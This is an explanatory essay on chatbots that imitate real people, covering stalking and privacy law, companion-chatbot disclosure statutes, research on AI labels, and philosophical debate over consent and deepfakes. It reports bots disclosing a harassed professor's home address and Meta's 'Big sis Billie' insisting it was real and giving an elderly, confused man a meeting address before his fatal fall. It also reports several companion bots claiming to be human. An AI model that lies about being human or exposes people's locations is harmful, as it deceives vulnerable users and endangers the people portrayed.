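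The bots were on CrushOn.ai and JanitorAI. The Guardian's *A man stalked a professor for six years* (2025) reports that one public bot invited users to seduce the professor. If a user asked where she lived, a bot could give her real address and add, "Why don't you come over?" Strangers drove to her house and parked outside. She and her husband installed cameras and hung sleigh bells on the inside door handles to hear anyone coming in. She began carrying pepper spray and knives.

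404 Media found that CrushOn.ai's rules already banned images of real people, including people the user knew personally. The site also ran partly on a version of Meta's Llama modified to remove its restrictions. Neither the site's policy nor Meta's licence stopped the bots from giving out a woman's address.

Florence's chatbots were a small part of a much longer campaign. Between 2008 and 2024 he harassed more than a dozen women, using 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025). He hacked accounts, posted thousands of fake sexual images and published victims' addresses. Police arrested him in September 2024.

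In April 2025 he pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child pornography. Each cyberstalking count carried up to five years in prison and the child pornography count up to 20, according to *Man Who Cyberstalked More Than a Half Dozen Women* (2025). On 23 July 2025 a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison and ten years of supervised release. The sentence covers everything he did, so it does not show what a court would impose for the chatbots alone.

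According to the Guardian, this is believed to be the first case in which prosecutors charged a stalker with using a chatbot to impersonate his victim. They used an existing law, and the bots' most dangerous output was text. The case is therefore a good precedent for bots that send strangers to someone's door, but a much weaker one for an ordinary romantic persona whose creator wishes the person no harm.

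A chat that nobody else sees will rarely amount to stalking. Even if the user knows that the person portrayed would be horrified, prosecutors would still have to prove that he intended to harass or intimidate her. If he sends her the transcripts, or uses the bot to plan how to follow her, the chat becomes evidence against him.

State harassment laws vary. In California, a victim can ask a court for a restraining order without waiting for a prosecutor. If she relies on a pattern of harassment, she must show that it was deliberate, was directed at her and served no legitimate purpose. She must also show that it seriously alarmed, annoyed or harassed her and caused her substantial emotional distress, and that a reasonable person would have reacted the same way. Repeatedly republishing a sexual bot of a former partner after she objects could meet that test. A secret bot cannot distress her until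 she learns of it, and even then she would have to show that its creator's conduct was directed at her.

### Defamation and emotional distress

To win a defamation case in the United States, the person portrayed must prove that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about her to a third person and that it damaged her reputation. Courts presume damage for some kinds of statement. She must also prove fault. A private person usually must show at least negligence, while a public figure must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

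Defamation can be hard to prove in role-play because readers may not take it as fact. In *Pring v. Penthouse* (1982), a former Miss Wyoming sued over a magazine story about a fictional Miss Wyoming whose sexual abilities made men levitate. A federal appeal court overturned the jury's award because nobody could reasonably have understood the story as a report of real events. A bot that describes an ordinary affair with a named colleague is more believable, particularly if it insists that it is the colleague. A clear fiction label would help the bot's creator against a defamation claim, but not under the DEFIANCE Act.

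A user who writes a persona and is the only person to read its replies has not told anyone else anything. The model provider's position is less clear, because its model has made statements to the user about the person portrayed. A Georgia court considered a similar situation in the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI*, after ChatGPT told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim and a reasonable reader, given the warnings about errors, would not have taken it as fact. A user who has asked for an imaginary romance has even less reason to believe what he reads.

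A claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress does not always require a false statement. The claimant must prove that the defendant's conduct was extreme and outrageous, that the defendant intended to cause severe distress or was reckless about causing it, and that she suffered such distress. Creating a humiliating sexual bot of a classmate and sharing it around the school could support a claim even if everyone knew it was fake.

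Celebrities face a further obstacle. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court rejected a preacher's claim over a parody advertisement that portrayed him describing sex with his mother. It held that a public figure cannot win damages for distress caused by a publication unless it contains a false statement of fact, made knowingly or recklessly. An openly fictional bot of a singer would probably have the same protection. A user who keeps a chat secret has not intended to distress anyone, and the person portrayed has not been distressed by it because she doesn't know about it.

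### Personal data in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018 and covers text as well as pictures. Personal data is any information relating to an identifiable living person, so a persona that contains a teacher's name, workplace and habits qualifies. Information about someone's sex life has extra protection. Invented details may also be personal data, because information can relate to a person without being true, but how far this applies to openly fictional material is unsettled.

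The regulation exempts an individual's "purely personal or household activity". A man who builds a copy of his former girlfriend on his own computer and shows it to nobody is probably exempt, but he loses the exemption if he publishes the bot for anyone to use. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice refused to apply the same exemption in an earlier law to a woman who had put information about her colleagues on a public website.

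The exemption also doesn't cover a company that supplies the means for such private use. If the man builds his copy on a companion app, the company behind the app still needs a lawful basis for handling his former girlfriend's messages. It might claim a legitimate interest in serving its customer, but it would have to weigh that interest against hers, and it would normally need her explicit consent to handle sexual information.

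The person portrayed can ask the company behind the app to erase her data if it has no lawful basis for holding them, even if she has no account. The company normally has a month to respond, and if it refuses, she can complain to a regulator or go to court. It may refuse where keeping the data is necessary for freedom of expression, an exception that helps a satirist more than a man using a folder of old messages. Erasure works best on the persona itself, such as a singer's biography in a system prompt. Deleting the biography does not remove what the model learned about her in training.

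A 2025 Court of Justice ruling, *Russmedia*, may lead to stricter duties for character marketplaces. The case concerned an online advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The Court held the advertising site jointly responsible for the personal data. It said the site should have identified advertisements with such sensitive information before publication and checked that the advertiser was the woman herself or had her consent. A court could reasonably require the same of a site that publishes sexual bots of named people, though the ruling does not extend to such sites.

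### Denmark, the United Kingdom and China

In 2025, Denmark's government proposed protecting everyone's likeness through copyright law. The draft would let people demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice that were shared publicly without their consent, with exceptions for parody and satire. It would protect ordinary people as much as celebrities, but it would not cover a text-only bot or one that its user keeps private. The law was planned to start on 31 March 2026, though it may not have taken effect then.

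The United Kingdom has no general right in a person's likeness. A celebrity can sue for "passing off" if a product falsely suggests that she endorses it, while a private person can use harassment, defamation or privacy law. The UK GDPR also applies, with the same household exemption. In England and Wales, the current offence of sharing an intimate image without consent took effect on 31 January 2024 and covers deepfakes. Since 6 February 2026 it has also been an offence to create an intimate deepfake of an adult, or ask for one, without her consent. This newer offence covers private use, which the Take It Down Act does not, but neither law covers text.

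In November 2024, the British regulator Ofcom warned platforms that the Online Safety Act can apply to chatbots that users create and share, including bots that imitate real people. The Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content, so it could help the person portrayed if a bot is part of a harassment campaign, but it does not make imitation itself illegal.

China's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2021, protects names, portraits, voices and reputation, and the Beijing Internet Court has applied personality rights in a case about a companion bot. China's personal-information law, in force since 1 November 2021, has a household exemption like Europe's. That exemption could cover someone who makes a copy of a former partner for personal use, but is less likely to cover someone who makes and sells such copies.

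In December 2025 China's internet regulator also published draft rules for AI services that simulate human personalities and interact emotionally with users, expressly including those that use text. The draft banned services from simulating an elderly user's relatives or other people close to the user. The final measures appear to apply from 15 July 2026 and to replace that ban with one on offering virtual relatives or partners to minors, but this should be checked against the official Chinese text. Both versions mainly protect the user, and neither ban would cover a 25-year-old's copy of his former girlfriend.

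### Which law fits which bot

| Type of bot | Law that applies | Who can act | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private text bot of a former partner | GDPR, against the company that hosts it | The former partner; a data regulator | The user is probably exempt, and she may never learn of the bot |
| Public sexual text bot of a private person | GDPR; sometimes harassment, defamation or emotional-distress law | The person portrayed; a data regulator | US intimate-image laws leave out text, and a fiction label weakens a defamation claim |
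| Public sexual text bot of a celebrity | Publicity law; GDPR; defamation if users believe it | The celebrity; a data regulator | Free-speech protection is stronger for fiction about public figures |
| Bot that gives strangers a person's address | US stalking law; state harassment law | Prosecutors; the victim, for a restraining order | Prosecutors must prove intent and at least two acts |
| Bot whose realistic nude images someone publishes | Take It Down Act; English intimate-image offences | Prosecutors; the FTC; the person depicted, by a removal request | The federal right to sue over forgeries is unsettled |
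| Bot that makes such images for one user only | English law on creating them; the DEFIANCE Act, if Congress passes it | Police and prosecutors in England and Wales; the victim, under the US bill | The Take It Down offence requires publication |
| Public bot with a cloned voice | Publicity law; GDPR; the Danish draft, if in force | The person portrayed; a data regulator | Sexual audio is outside the Take It Down Act |

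## When does role-play deceive someone?

A clear fiction label lets readers know that a scene is invented, but a persona bot can mislead people about more than the scene. Someone might wrongly believe any of four things:

- A human is typing the replies.
- The real person is typing them.
- The real person approved the bot.
- What the bot says about the real person is true.

Anyone who thinks a singer is typing must also think a human is typing, but otherwise a user can hold one false belief about a bot without holding another. A fan may know that software writes every reply and still assume that the singer licensed it. Another fan may know that the singer had nothing to do with the bot, yet believe its story about a feud with her drummer because they assume the model was trained on her interviews.

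How easily each belief arises depends on how a person came across the bot.

| False belief | The user who wrote the persona | Another user who finds the bot | A third party shown the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human is typing | Unlikely at first, possible later | Possible, especially if the bot claims to be human | Easy, because a screenshot may show no label |
| The real person is typing | Very unlikely | Possible if the bot has a real name and picture | Easy if it looks like an ordinary text exchange |
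| The real person approved the bot | Possible if the site supplies the person's voice | Easy if the bot looks like an official product | Possible |
| What it says about the person is true | Possible whenever the model adds details | Possible | Easy for anyone who thinks the person wrote it |

Labels help third parties least. Suppose a man shows friends affectionate messages from a chatbot that imitates his colleague and tells them she sent them. Even if the app clearly labels the bot, his friends never see the label. He knows the messages are fake, but his friends now believe his colleague sent them, and she has to deal with the consequences.

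### Can the author of a persona be deceived?

There is a good argument that a user who sets up the role-play himself can't be deceived by it. Someone who types "You are Ilse Corvane, the singer" knows that Corvane is not replying, just as a novelist knows that his characters did not write their own dialogue. If the user later enjoys pretending that Corvane is replying, that doesn't mean anyone has tricked him.

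That argument applies to who is typing, not to what the bot says. The author may have written four lines, but the model writes thousands. Some of its details come from real interviews and others are invented, and nothing shows which are which.

Suppose a man uses two years of messages to build a chatbot that imitates his former girlfriend, and asks it why she left. It answers that she was afraid of commitment and still misses him. He knows that software produced the answer, but he may believe it because the software drew on all her messages. If he then turns up at her flat, she has to deal with the consequences of his mistake.

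Someone who creates a persona can also be wrong about whether the real person approved it. ParentsTogether Action researchers found accurate celebrity voices on Character.AI but could not tell whether the celebrities had agreed to their use. A user who picks one of these voices for his own persona cannot tell either.

Long use raises a different difficulty, because people can respond emotionally to a chatbot they know is artificial. People confided in ELIZA, a 1966 program that turned their own sentences back into questions, and Rijo notes that this alarmed its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots. A language model had classified the posts as probably written by teenagers. In these posts, knowing that the companion was artificial did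 not prevent guilt, a sense of obligation, grief or distress.

The researchers searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse, so the study can't show how common these feelings are. People can also grieve without being deceived, just as they cry at films. The study is better evidence that users can be harmed even when they know they are talking to a chatbot than that they forget this.

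Some users seem to forget, or never to know, that they are talking to software. Kitson (2026) reports in *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn* that the psychologist Sherry Turkle is concerned about children who are convinced that a person is inside the computer or phone. The evidence comes from interviews with their parents, but it suggests that someone can open the app themselves without understanding what is in it. An adult with dementia may not understand either, even if he did a year earlier.

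### The death of a man who set out to meet "Big sis Billie"

*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey. A stroke in 2017 had ended his career. By early 2025 he had bouts of confusion and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

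The bot he met on Facebook Messenger was a later version of "Billie", an older-sister figure with Kendall Jenner's likeness. Billie was one of 28 AI characters, many of them affiliated with famous people, that Meta launched in autumn 2023. Meta compared the characters to actors playing roles, a distinction that Fortune (2023) suggested younger users might miss. Meta deleted the characters within a year but kept a version of Billie, now called "Big sis Billie", with the same opening line and a picture of a different dark-haired woman.

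Wongbandue's first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typing error. The bot's replies were flirtatious from then on, although he never asked for romantic role-play. He told it he had had a stroke and was confused. When it proposed a meeting, he asked repeatedly whether it was real. It answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" and gave him a New York address and a door code. On the evening of 25 March he hurried off to catch a train, despite his family's efforts to stop him. He fell near a car park, injuring his head and neck, and died three days later.

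Meta had put a line at the top of the chat stating that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed visible in small type under the name. So did a blue tick, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic.

Wongbandue seems to have believed that a human was typing. Nothing in the account suggests that he thought he was talking to Jenner, and Meta stressed that the bot did not claim to be her, so the case did not involve impersonating a living person. But if a bot playing a real singer gave the same answer, the answer would be false about her as well as about the bot, and a fan who was deceived could find out where she actually lives.

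His daughter Julie thought he would probably have doubted that anyone was waiting for him if the bot had not told him it was real. Nobody can be sure of that, given his condition. But he asked more than once, so the bot had several chances to answer honestly.

Meta's internal standards for chatbot behaviour ran to more than 200 pages but placed no restriction on bots telling users they were real or suggesting meetings. Four months after the death, Billie and other Meta characters still claimed to be real and suggested meetings in chats with a Reuters reporter. The celebrity bots that Reuters tested also claimed to be real.

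### Asking a bot whether it is human

Bots on companion services still commonly claim to be human. Phillips writes in *The Ticker Tape* that in early November 2026 she asked bots on five of these services whether they were human. Of the seven bots she quotes, five said they were human or mostly human.

When Phillips asked chatbots whether they were human, only Pi replied plainly that it was an AI. On Character.AI, a time traveller character answered "Yes, I am" and Oscar Wilde said he was "quite human". A Kindroid bot said it was born human and bleeds. One bot on Nastia called itself "fully flesh and blood" and asked what had made her wonder, while another admitted to being "not quite human". A Nomi bot said it definitely thought it was human, but when Phillips asked whether anyone on the platform was AI, it could not say whether it was one itself.

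Seven bots are too few to estimate a rate, and some of the replies can be read as innocent. A user who asks a time traveller whether he is human may be playing along, and nobody would think the real Wilde was replying. The Nastia bot's claim to be flesh and blood is harder to excuse, because Phillips had opened with a plain question and there was no obvious story to keep up.

Users who don't ask whether they are talking to a chatbot may not notice either. *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reports that two advanced language models convinced people they were human. In an experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, published in 2025, participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a model side by side and then decided which was the human. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when its prompt described a human-like persona, but only 36% without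 one.

Those participants knew that one of the two was a machine and were trying to identify it. A fan who receives a flirtatious message from an account with a singer's name has not been warned that the sender might be a machine.

### What the law makes operators disclose

Two American states have laws written for companion chatbots: California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), which added Article 47 to New York's business law. New York has since passed a stricter law for minors, *S. 9051--B* (2026), which will become Article 48. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act covers AI systems that interact directly with people, whether or not they are companions. The FTC's impersonation rule predates these companion laws and targets fraud.

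| Rule | Trigger | When users must be told | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | A reasonable person would mistake the companion chatbot for a human; for known minors, any use | No set time for adults; at least every three hours for known minors | An injured person can sue for $1,000 per violation or actual losses, whichever is greater | In force since 1 January 2026 |
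| New York, Article 47 | Any use of an AI companion | At the start, but no more than once a day, and at least every three hours in a continuing chat | Up to $15,000 a day | In force since 5 November 2025 |
| New York, Article 48 | A bot suggests that it is human to a minor, or to anyone whose age the operator has not checked | No notice is enough, because the law bans the output | Up to $25,000 per violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
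| EU AI Act, Article 50 | An AI system interacts directly with people, unless its nature is obvious | By the first interaction | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Start date of 2 August 2026 |
| FTC impersonation rule | Someone falsely poses as a business or government body, or claims its approval | No duty to notify | Up to $53,088 per violation | In force since 1 April 2024 |

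California's test depends on what a reasonable person would think, which is a problem for someone in Wongbandue's condition. A company could argue that a reasonable person would have noticed the letters "AI" under Billie's name. His family could answer that a blue tick, an address and repeated assurances would mislead almost anyone. Even if the family won that point, the line at the top of the chat might count as the required notice.

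New York requires a notice whether or not anyone would be misled. But that notice could also scroll out of sight, and a conversation as long as his, about a thousand words, may end before the three-hour reminder is due. If he had returned on another day, he would have seen a new notice. Neither law expressly forbids a bot to contradict the notice a minute later, although a court might decide that a notice is not "clear" if the bot denies it.

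The definitions leave gaps too. New York's covers only systems that retain information from earlier interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. A system must do all three, so a singer's bot that forgets each conversation might not be covered. California's definition is broader, but it leaves uncertainty about general-purpose products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. That uncertainty affects anyone who pastes a persona into an ordinary assistant. In September 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1119*, a law on children's safety, amended the section that contains the notice duty.

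SB 243 might help the person portrayed, because it allows "a person" injured by a violation to sue and does not require that person to be a user. Suppose a fan who saw no notice comes to a singer's house because a bot playing her invited him. She could try to sue the operator, but she would have to show that the missing notice caused her injury, which is harder than showing that the bot caused it.

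New York's Article 48 directly regulates chatbots' claims to be human. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026 (Levy 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Operators may not give minors a bot whose output suggests that it is a human character, "real or fictional", or that it has a personal relationship with the user. The ban also covers adults until the operator has checked their age, and ticking a box to claim adulthood does not count. A romance with an imitation singer would break several of these rules. Once an adult passes the check, the bot may claim to be human, subject to the notice under Article 47.

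Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, which could complicate enforcement. A ban on suggesting that a fictional character is human could also apply to a detective story with no romance and no real person in it.

Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, a provider does not have to tell users that they are dealing with AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant person. A companion app could rely on this exception when the user wrote the persona himself, but less easily when a stranger follows a link to a bot with a real singer's name and picture. Article 50 also requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, but the Act defines a deepfake as image, audio or video, so this duty does not cover imitation in text.

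The FTC's impersonation rule does not cover individuals as such. It could apply if a bot falsely posed as a company's chief executive to sell something, since the rule covers impersonation of a business's officers. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to individuals, including false claims that a person had endorsed something, but it is not known to have adopted the extension. The agency can still use its general powers against deceptive business practices, whether they involve imitating a company or an individual.

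### What an AI notice leaves out

A notice that the user is talking to AI corrects the belief that the singer, or any other human, is typing. But the user can't learn from it whether she agreed to the bot. An operator can meet its duty to notify under the companion laws and Article 50 without mentioning her.

A notice that a chatbot is AI may even make users more likely to think the real person approved it, because a licensed copy would carry the same notice. Tony Robbins sold access to a licensed chatbot of himself while YesChat offered imitations of him. Both could truthfully have told customers that they were talking to AI, but the notice would not have shown which chatbot Robbins had approved.

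A more useful label for a bot of the invented singer would be: "Unofficial AI. Ilse Corvane has not approved this bot, and its stories about her are invented." Platforms often won't know whether a creator had permission, but they could use this wording by default and change it when someone supplies proof. The label still wouldn't help someone who sees only a screenshot.

### Do labels and reminders work?

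People can believe that an AI wrote a message and still be persuaded by it as much as they would be without a label. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it. The messages shifted opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that shift. If the result carries over to persona bots, a fan chatting with a bot that plays a singer may accept that an AI is writing and still believe its gossip about the singer.

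Labels seem to affect how comforting a reply feels. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, published in 2025, Matan Rubin and colleagues showed people AI-written responses labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. Participants found the responses more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. A notice that a chatbot is an AI might therefore weaken its emotional pull, at least at first.

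An older experiment by Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner (2018) points the other way. Its 98 participants talked about either facts or feelings with a partner who was always a person, though some believed it was a chatbot. Talking about feelings helped them as much when they believed the partner was a chatbot as when they believed it was a person.

All these experiments used brief encounters, and none involved a romance or an imitation of a living person. They give no reason to prefer reminding users every three hours over reminding them every ten minutes or only when they ask.

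Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026 that repeated reminders that a companion isn't human may also do harm. They argued that most people who seek out a companion already know it isn't human, and some confide in it for that reason. The reminders may add to the distress that led a lonely person to the companion, without weakening the attachment. This argument is based on research on companion users rather than a trial of reminders, so the size of the risk is unknown.

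The objection is strongest against timed reminders, which interrupt everyone. It is much weaker against a truthful answer to someone who sincerely asks whether the bot is real, as Wongbandue did. A confused user who never asks would still need a notice that stays on the screen.

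## Is it wrong if nobody is deceived, and what does consent change?

Suppose the notices work, and a fan who pastes the Ilse Corvane persona into an assistant knows that software writes every reply. He role-plays dating her by text for an hour, tells nobody and deletes the chat. He has deceived no one, and most of the laws that might help Corvane require an audience, a picture or a sale. If he has wronged her, it must be for some other reason. Philosophers have debated this for several years, though mostly in the case of sexual deepfakes.

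### The case for leaving the fan alone

Most people think that nobody needs permission to have a sexual fantasy about someone else. Corvane has no say over what a stranger imagines about her, and she would have none if he wrote it down in a diary. A private text chat is similar to a diary, except that a chatbot writes half of it.

People have also long written fiction about real people. The Brontë children made the Duke of Wellington and his sons the heroes of their sagas. Archive of Our Own, a large non-profit site for fan fiction, accepts real-person fiction, including explicit stories. The site doesn't treat such a story as harassment in itself, but may do so if the writer deliberately brings it to the attention of the person it depicts. FanFiction.net, an older site, bans stories about living actors and musicians. Many fans who write real-person fiction make it a rule to keep their stories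 away from the people depicted.

Kieserman and colleagues point out that fans role-played in text, improvising scenes together on sites such as LiveJournal, long before Character.AI existed.

These precedents support the private chat better than a public bot. A marketplace bot can use Corvane's name and picture, speak in the first person, and turn up when anyone searches for her. That makes it hard to follow the fans' rule about keeping stories away from their subjects. Even the private chat is less private than a diary, because the company running the assistant may keep a copy.

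### Öhman's dilemma

In 2020 the philosopher Carl Öhman described the "pervert's dilemma". *Deepfakes at face value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) restates his test case, in which a man makes a pornographic deepfake of a woman from pictures she has put online. The technology guarantees that she will never find out and that nobody else will ever see it.

Öhman thinks most people would still say the man does something wrong. But most people also accept private sexual fantasies about real people, and it is hard to find a moral difference between the fantasy and the video under these conditions. Anyone who holds both views has to find that difference or give up one of the views.

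Öhman's solution is to judge the practice of making sexual deepfakes as well as the single act. On this view, a video considered alone is no worse than a fantasy, but men make most sexual deepfakes, mostly of women, and the practice helps reduce women to sexual objects. Kirkpatrick replies that this explains why deepfakes are bad for women, but not what is wrong with making one. Kirkpatrick argues that the video would wrong its victim even if he were a rich, white, heterosexual man.

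The dilemma is harder for text, because a typed scene is closer to a fantasy than a realistic video is. Öhman's solution may also fit persona bots less well. Kieserman and colleagues found that the intimate characters on Character.AI were predominantly masculine and often had power over the user, for example as a boss. Most of those characters are fictional, and their descriptions don't show who uses them, but the finding doesn't support the assumption that persona bots are mainly made by men to imitate women.

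The assumption may be truer of bots that imitate colleagues and former girlfriends. In *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, Mahr (2026) argues that the central harm of deepfake pornography comes from making and circulating it without consent, whether or not it fools viewers. This account fits a sexual bot of a classmate well, but it fits the fan's chat with Corvane less well because that chat never circulates.

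### Does a person have a right over imitations in text?

In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, De Ruiter (2021) judges a deepfake above all by whether the person portrayed would object, but also by whether it deceives viewers and what its maker intended. De Ruiter argues that people have a right to influence how realistic digital copies of their image and voice portray them, because others know them by their faces and voices. On this view, a non-consensual pornographic video would wrong its target even if nobody else saw it.

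The fan's text chat uses neither Corvane's face nor her voice. De Ruiter contrasts deepfakes with books and cartoons, which tell invented stories without using data that represent a real person's image or voice. On this account, Corvane's objection to the chat is much like an objection to a novel, and becomes far stronger if the fan adds her cloned voice. One could argue for extending the right to text because people also recognise their friends by how they write.

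The philosophers Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins base their objection on a person's social identity. They argue that distributing false sexual representations of someone without her consent interferes with her control over her relationships. They are not convinced that making and watching a deepfake in private is wrong in itself, so their argument probably wouldn't apply to Corvane's fan. It is a good reason to object to a sexual bot of a teacher that pupils pass around, because they may see her differently in class even if they know the bot is fiction.

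Kirkpatrick tries to identify a wrong in the private act itself. He argues that people have an interest in deciding who may act in their name, apart from any interest in avoiding harm. Suppose A owes B £50 and intends to pay, but B steals A's chequebook and forges a cheque for exactly that amount. B has still wronged A, because only A had the authority to write the cheque. In his view, a deepfake similarly takes a performance that only the person portrayed could authorise. Labelling the deepfake as fake doesn't remove this wrong, just as admitting to a forgery doesn't make it acceptable.

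Kirkpatrick allows for art by distinguishing depiction from simulation. A portrait painter interprets a person through his own skill, so the painting is his act. Deepfake software processes data from a person's face and voice to generate a performance presented as that person's own. Fantasising over someone's yearbook photograph is neither, because the viewer makes nothing.

As Kirkpatrick states it, the right covers biometric features, so it doesn't cover text. But his reasoning could apply more widely. A novelist would have written Corvane's replies, whereas her fan had a model generate them in her name, using what it had learned from her interviews and songs.

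The fan can fairly answer that Kirkpatrick would presumably call the same conversation a depiction, and allow it, if the fan had typed both halves himself. It would be odd if Corvane had a serious complaint about one transcript and none about an identical one. The cheque is also a poor comparison. Kirkpatrick says that B wrongs A even if B dies before cashing it, but B meant to cash it, whereas the fan never presents the chat as Corvane's.

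Kirkpatrick accepts that some readers will not share the intuition that private deepfakes are wrong, and calls this "a genuine intuition stalemate". For people who already have the intuition, his account explains why private deepfakes are wrong, so it matters how many people have it.

### What surveys have found

Öhman offered no data for his claim about most people's intuitions. Later surveys provide some, but they cover images and video only.

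Natalie Grace Brigham and colleagues (2024) asked 315 people in the United States about hypothetical deepfakes made of them without their consent. Respondents strongly opposed making such deepfakes and opposed sharing them even more, especially if they showed a sexual act. Some were more tolerant of people who only sought out the deepfakes. Answers also varied with the respondent's gender and relationship to the imagined creator.

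Dean Fido, Jaya Rao and Craig Harper (2022) found that people judged sexual deepfakes less harshly when the creator kept them for his own gratification than when he shared them, and also when the victim was a celebrity. This is some support for treating the fan who keeps a bot private differently from someone who publishes one, though people who judged private use less harshly did not necessarily approve of it.

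Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace (2021) surveyed a representative sample of American adults, who overwhelmingly wanted criminal penalties for creating pornographic deepfakes without consent. Labelling the videos as fictional made non-sexual deepfakes seem less wrong, but not pornographic ones. Most Americans therefore seem to share Kirkpatrick's view of disclaimers, at least for sexual videos.

Rebecca Umbach and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries and found that they generally considered synthetic intimate images harmful. Of the respondents, 2.2% said they had been victims and 1.8% admitted to creating, sharing or threatening to share such images.

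People might well be more tolerant of an imaginary date in text, since it doesn't show anyone's body. These surveys can't show how much more tolerant they would be, or whether they would see an explicit chat as more like a story or a video.

### What changes when the copy answers

A persona bot replies, and the user can tell it what to do next, but the arguments so far treat the imitation as something a person makes and then looks at.

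Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, call sexual deepfakes a form of "virtual domination". They describe forum users who casually ordered videos of particular actresses in particular sex acts. Some users wanted videos of former girlfriends or acquaintances. Rini and Cohen think power is part of why these users need a specific woman who does whatever they demand.

A persona bot fits that description better than a video does in one respect, because its user gives it orders throughout the conversation. If the bot refuses, he can regenerate the reply or rewrite the persona until it complies. He can therefore stop the copy of a colleague from refusing him or ending the conversation, which he could never do with the colleague herself.

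But fictional lovers can't refuse their authors either, and few people think a love song wrongs its subject. A user might also write a version of Corvane who turns him down. "Domination" seems the wrong word for an affectionate hour with an imaginary singer, though it fits much better when a man builds a copy of a colleague who rejected him and makes it apologise and beg.

Users can also rehearse real conversations with a chatbot copy. Someone might practise telling a former partner to stop calling, which is a good use even though the former partner never agreed to be copied. But a man might also ask a chatbot copy of a colleague out fifty times and hear "yes" each time. If he then expects the same answer from the real colleague, she has to deal with a confidence she did nothing to encourage.

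He would have little reason for that confidence. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes research on digital copies of survey respondents, each built from more than 500 of the person's own answers. Across 19 studies, the copies' responses correlated only weakly with the real people's (0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match). The copies weren't romantic, but the result is a reason not to treat a bot's answer as a prediction of hers.

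The problem appeared in a 1990 episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, in which a shy engineer makes interactive copies of his crewmates, whom he finds difficult in person. The ship's counsellor defends fantasy as healthy but changes her mind when she meets the copy of herself.

Rini and Cohen also describe "illocutionary harm", in which someone has to speak publicly when she would rather have said nothing. This harm needs an audience but no deception. They illustrate it with a legend that the politician Lyndon Johnson wanted to spread an unbelievable sexual rumour about an opponent just to make him deny it. A public sexual bot of a teacher could put her in the same position, in text as easily as in video, even if every pupil knew it was fake.

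### Do fame, sex work or past intimacy change the answer?

Users have more material to draw on when the person is famous, and a private fantasy is less likely to affect that person. Corvane will probably never meet her fan, but a user who role-plays with a version of a colleague may sit beside her the next morning. Public figures also have to accept more satire and comment than private people do. But a singer who invites the public to discuss her music hasn't consented to strangers publishing a sexual version of her.

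Private people have a stronger complaint than celebrities about a secret bot, because its maker is more likely to know them and treat them differently. The difference is smaller for public bots, because a bot of a celebrity reaches more people, but one of a private person may reach everyone who matters to her.

Sex work doesn't weaken the need for consent. Kirkpatrick imagines a deepfake that reproduces, frame by frame, a scene that a pornographic actor filmed and released, so it shows nothing new or false about the actor. Kirkpatrick argues that it still wrongs the actor, who agreed to make that film but not to let someone else generate another. Rini and Cohen add that people who make face-swapped videos also don't ask for consent from the performers whose bodies appear in them.

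The same applies to text. A performer who sells explicit messages chooses her customers, her price and what she writes. The performer who tested Meta's assistant on herself had made none of these choices about Muse. An unlicensed copy may also take her customers.

Past intimacy can make an imitation worse. Kirkpatrick says that someone may have permitted only a partner to see genuine intimate images of them. By the same reasoning, a woman who sent her boyfriend explicit messages to read didn't thereby agree that he could use them to generate new ones after she left.

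### Copies of former partners

People who build these copies often have sympathetic reasons. NDTV, citing the South China Morning Post, describes the Chinese trend as a way of coping with break-ups. One user said he spent a whole night training a copy of his former girlfriend. When she finally "appeared" on WeChat, Zhang reports, he wrote, "All my efforts were worth it."

*Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025) asks whether someone who copies a former partner to keep some form of connection would "genuinely need that person's consent". Nobody needs permission to reread old letters, and a grieving man who writes an imaginary reply from his girlfriend does not obviously wrong her.

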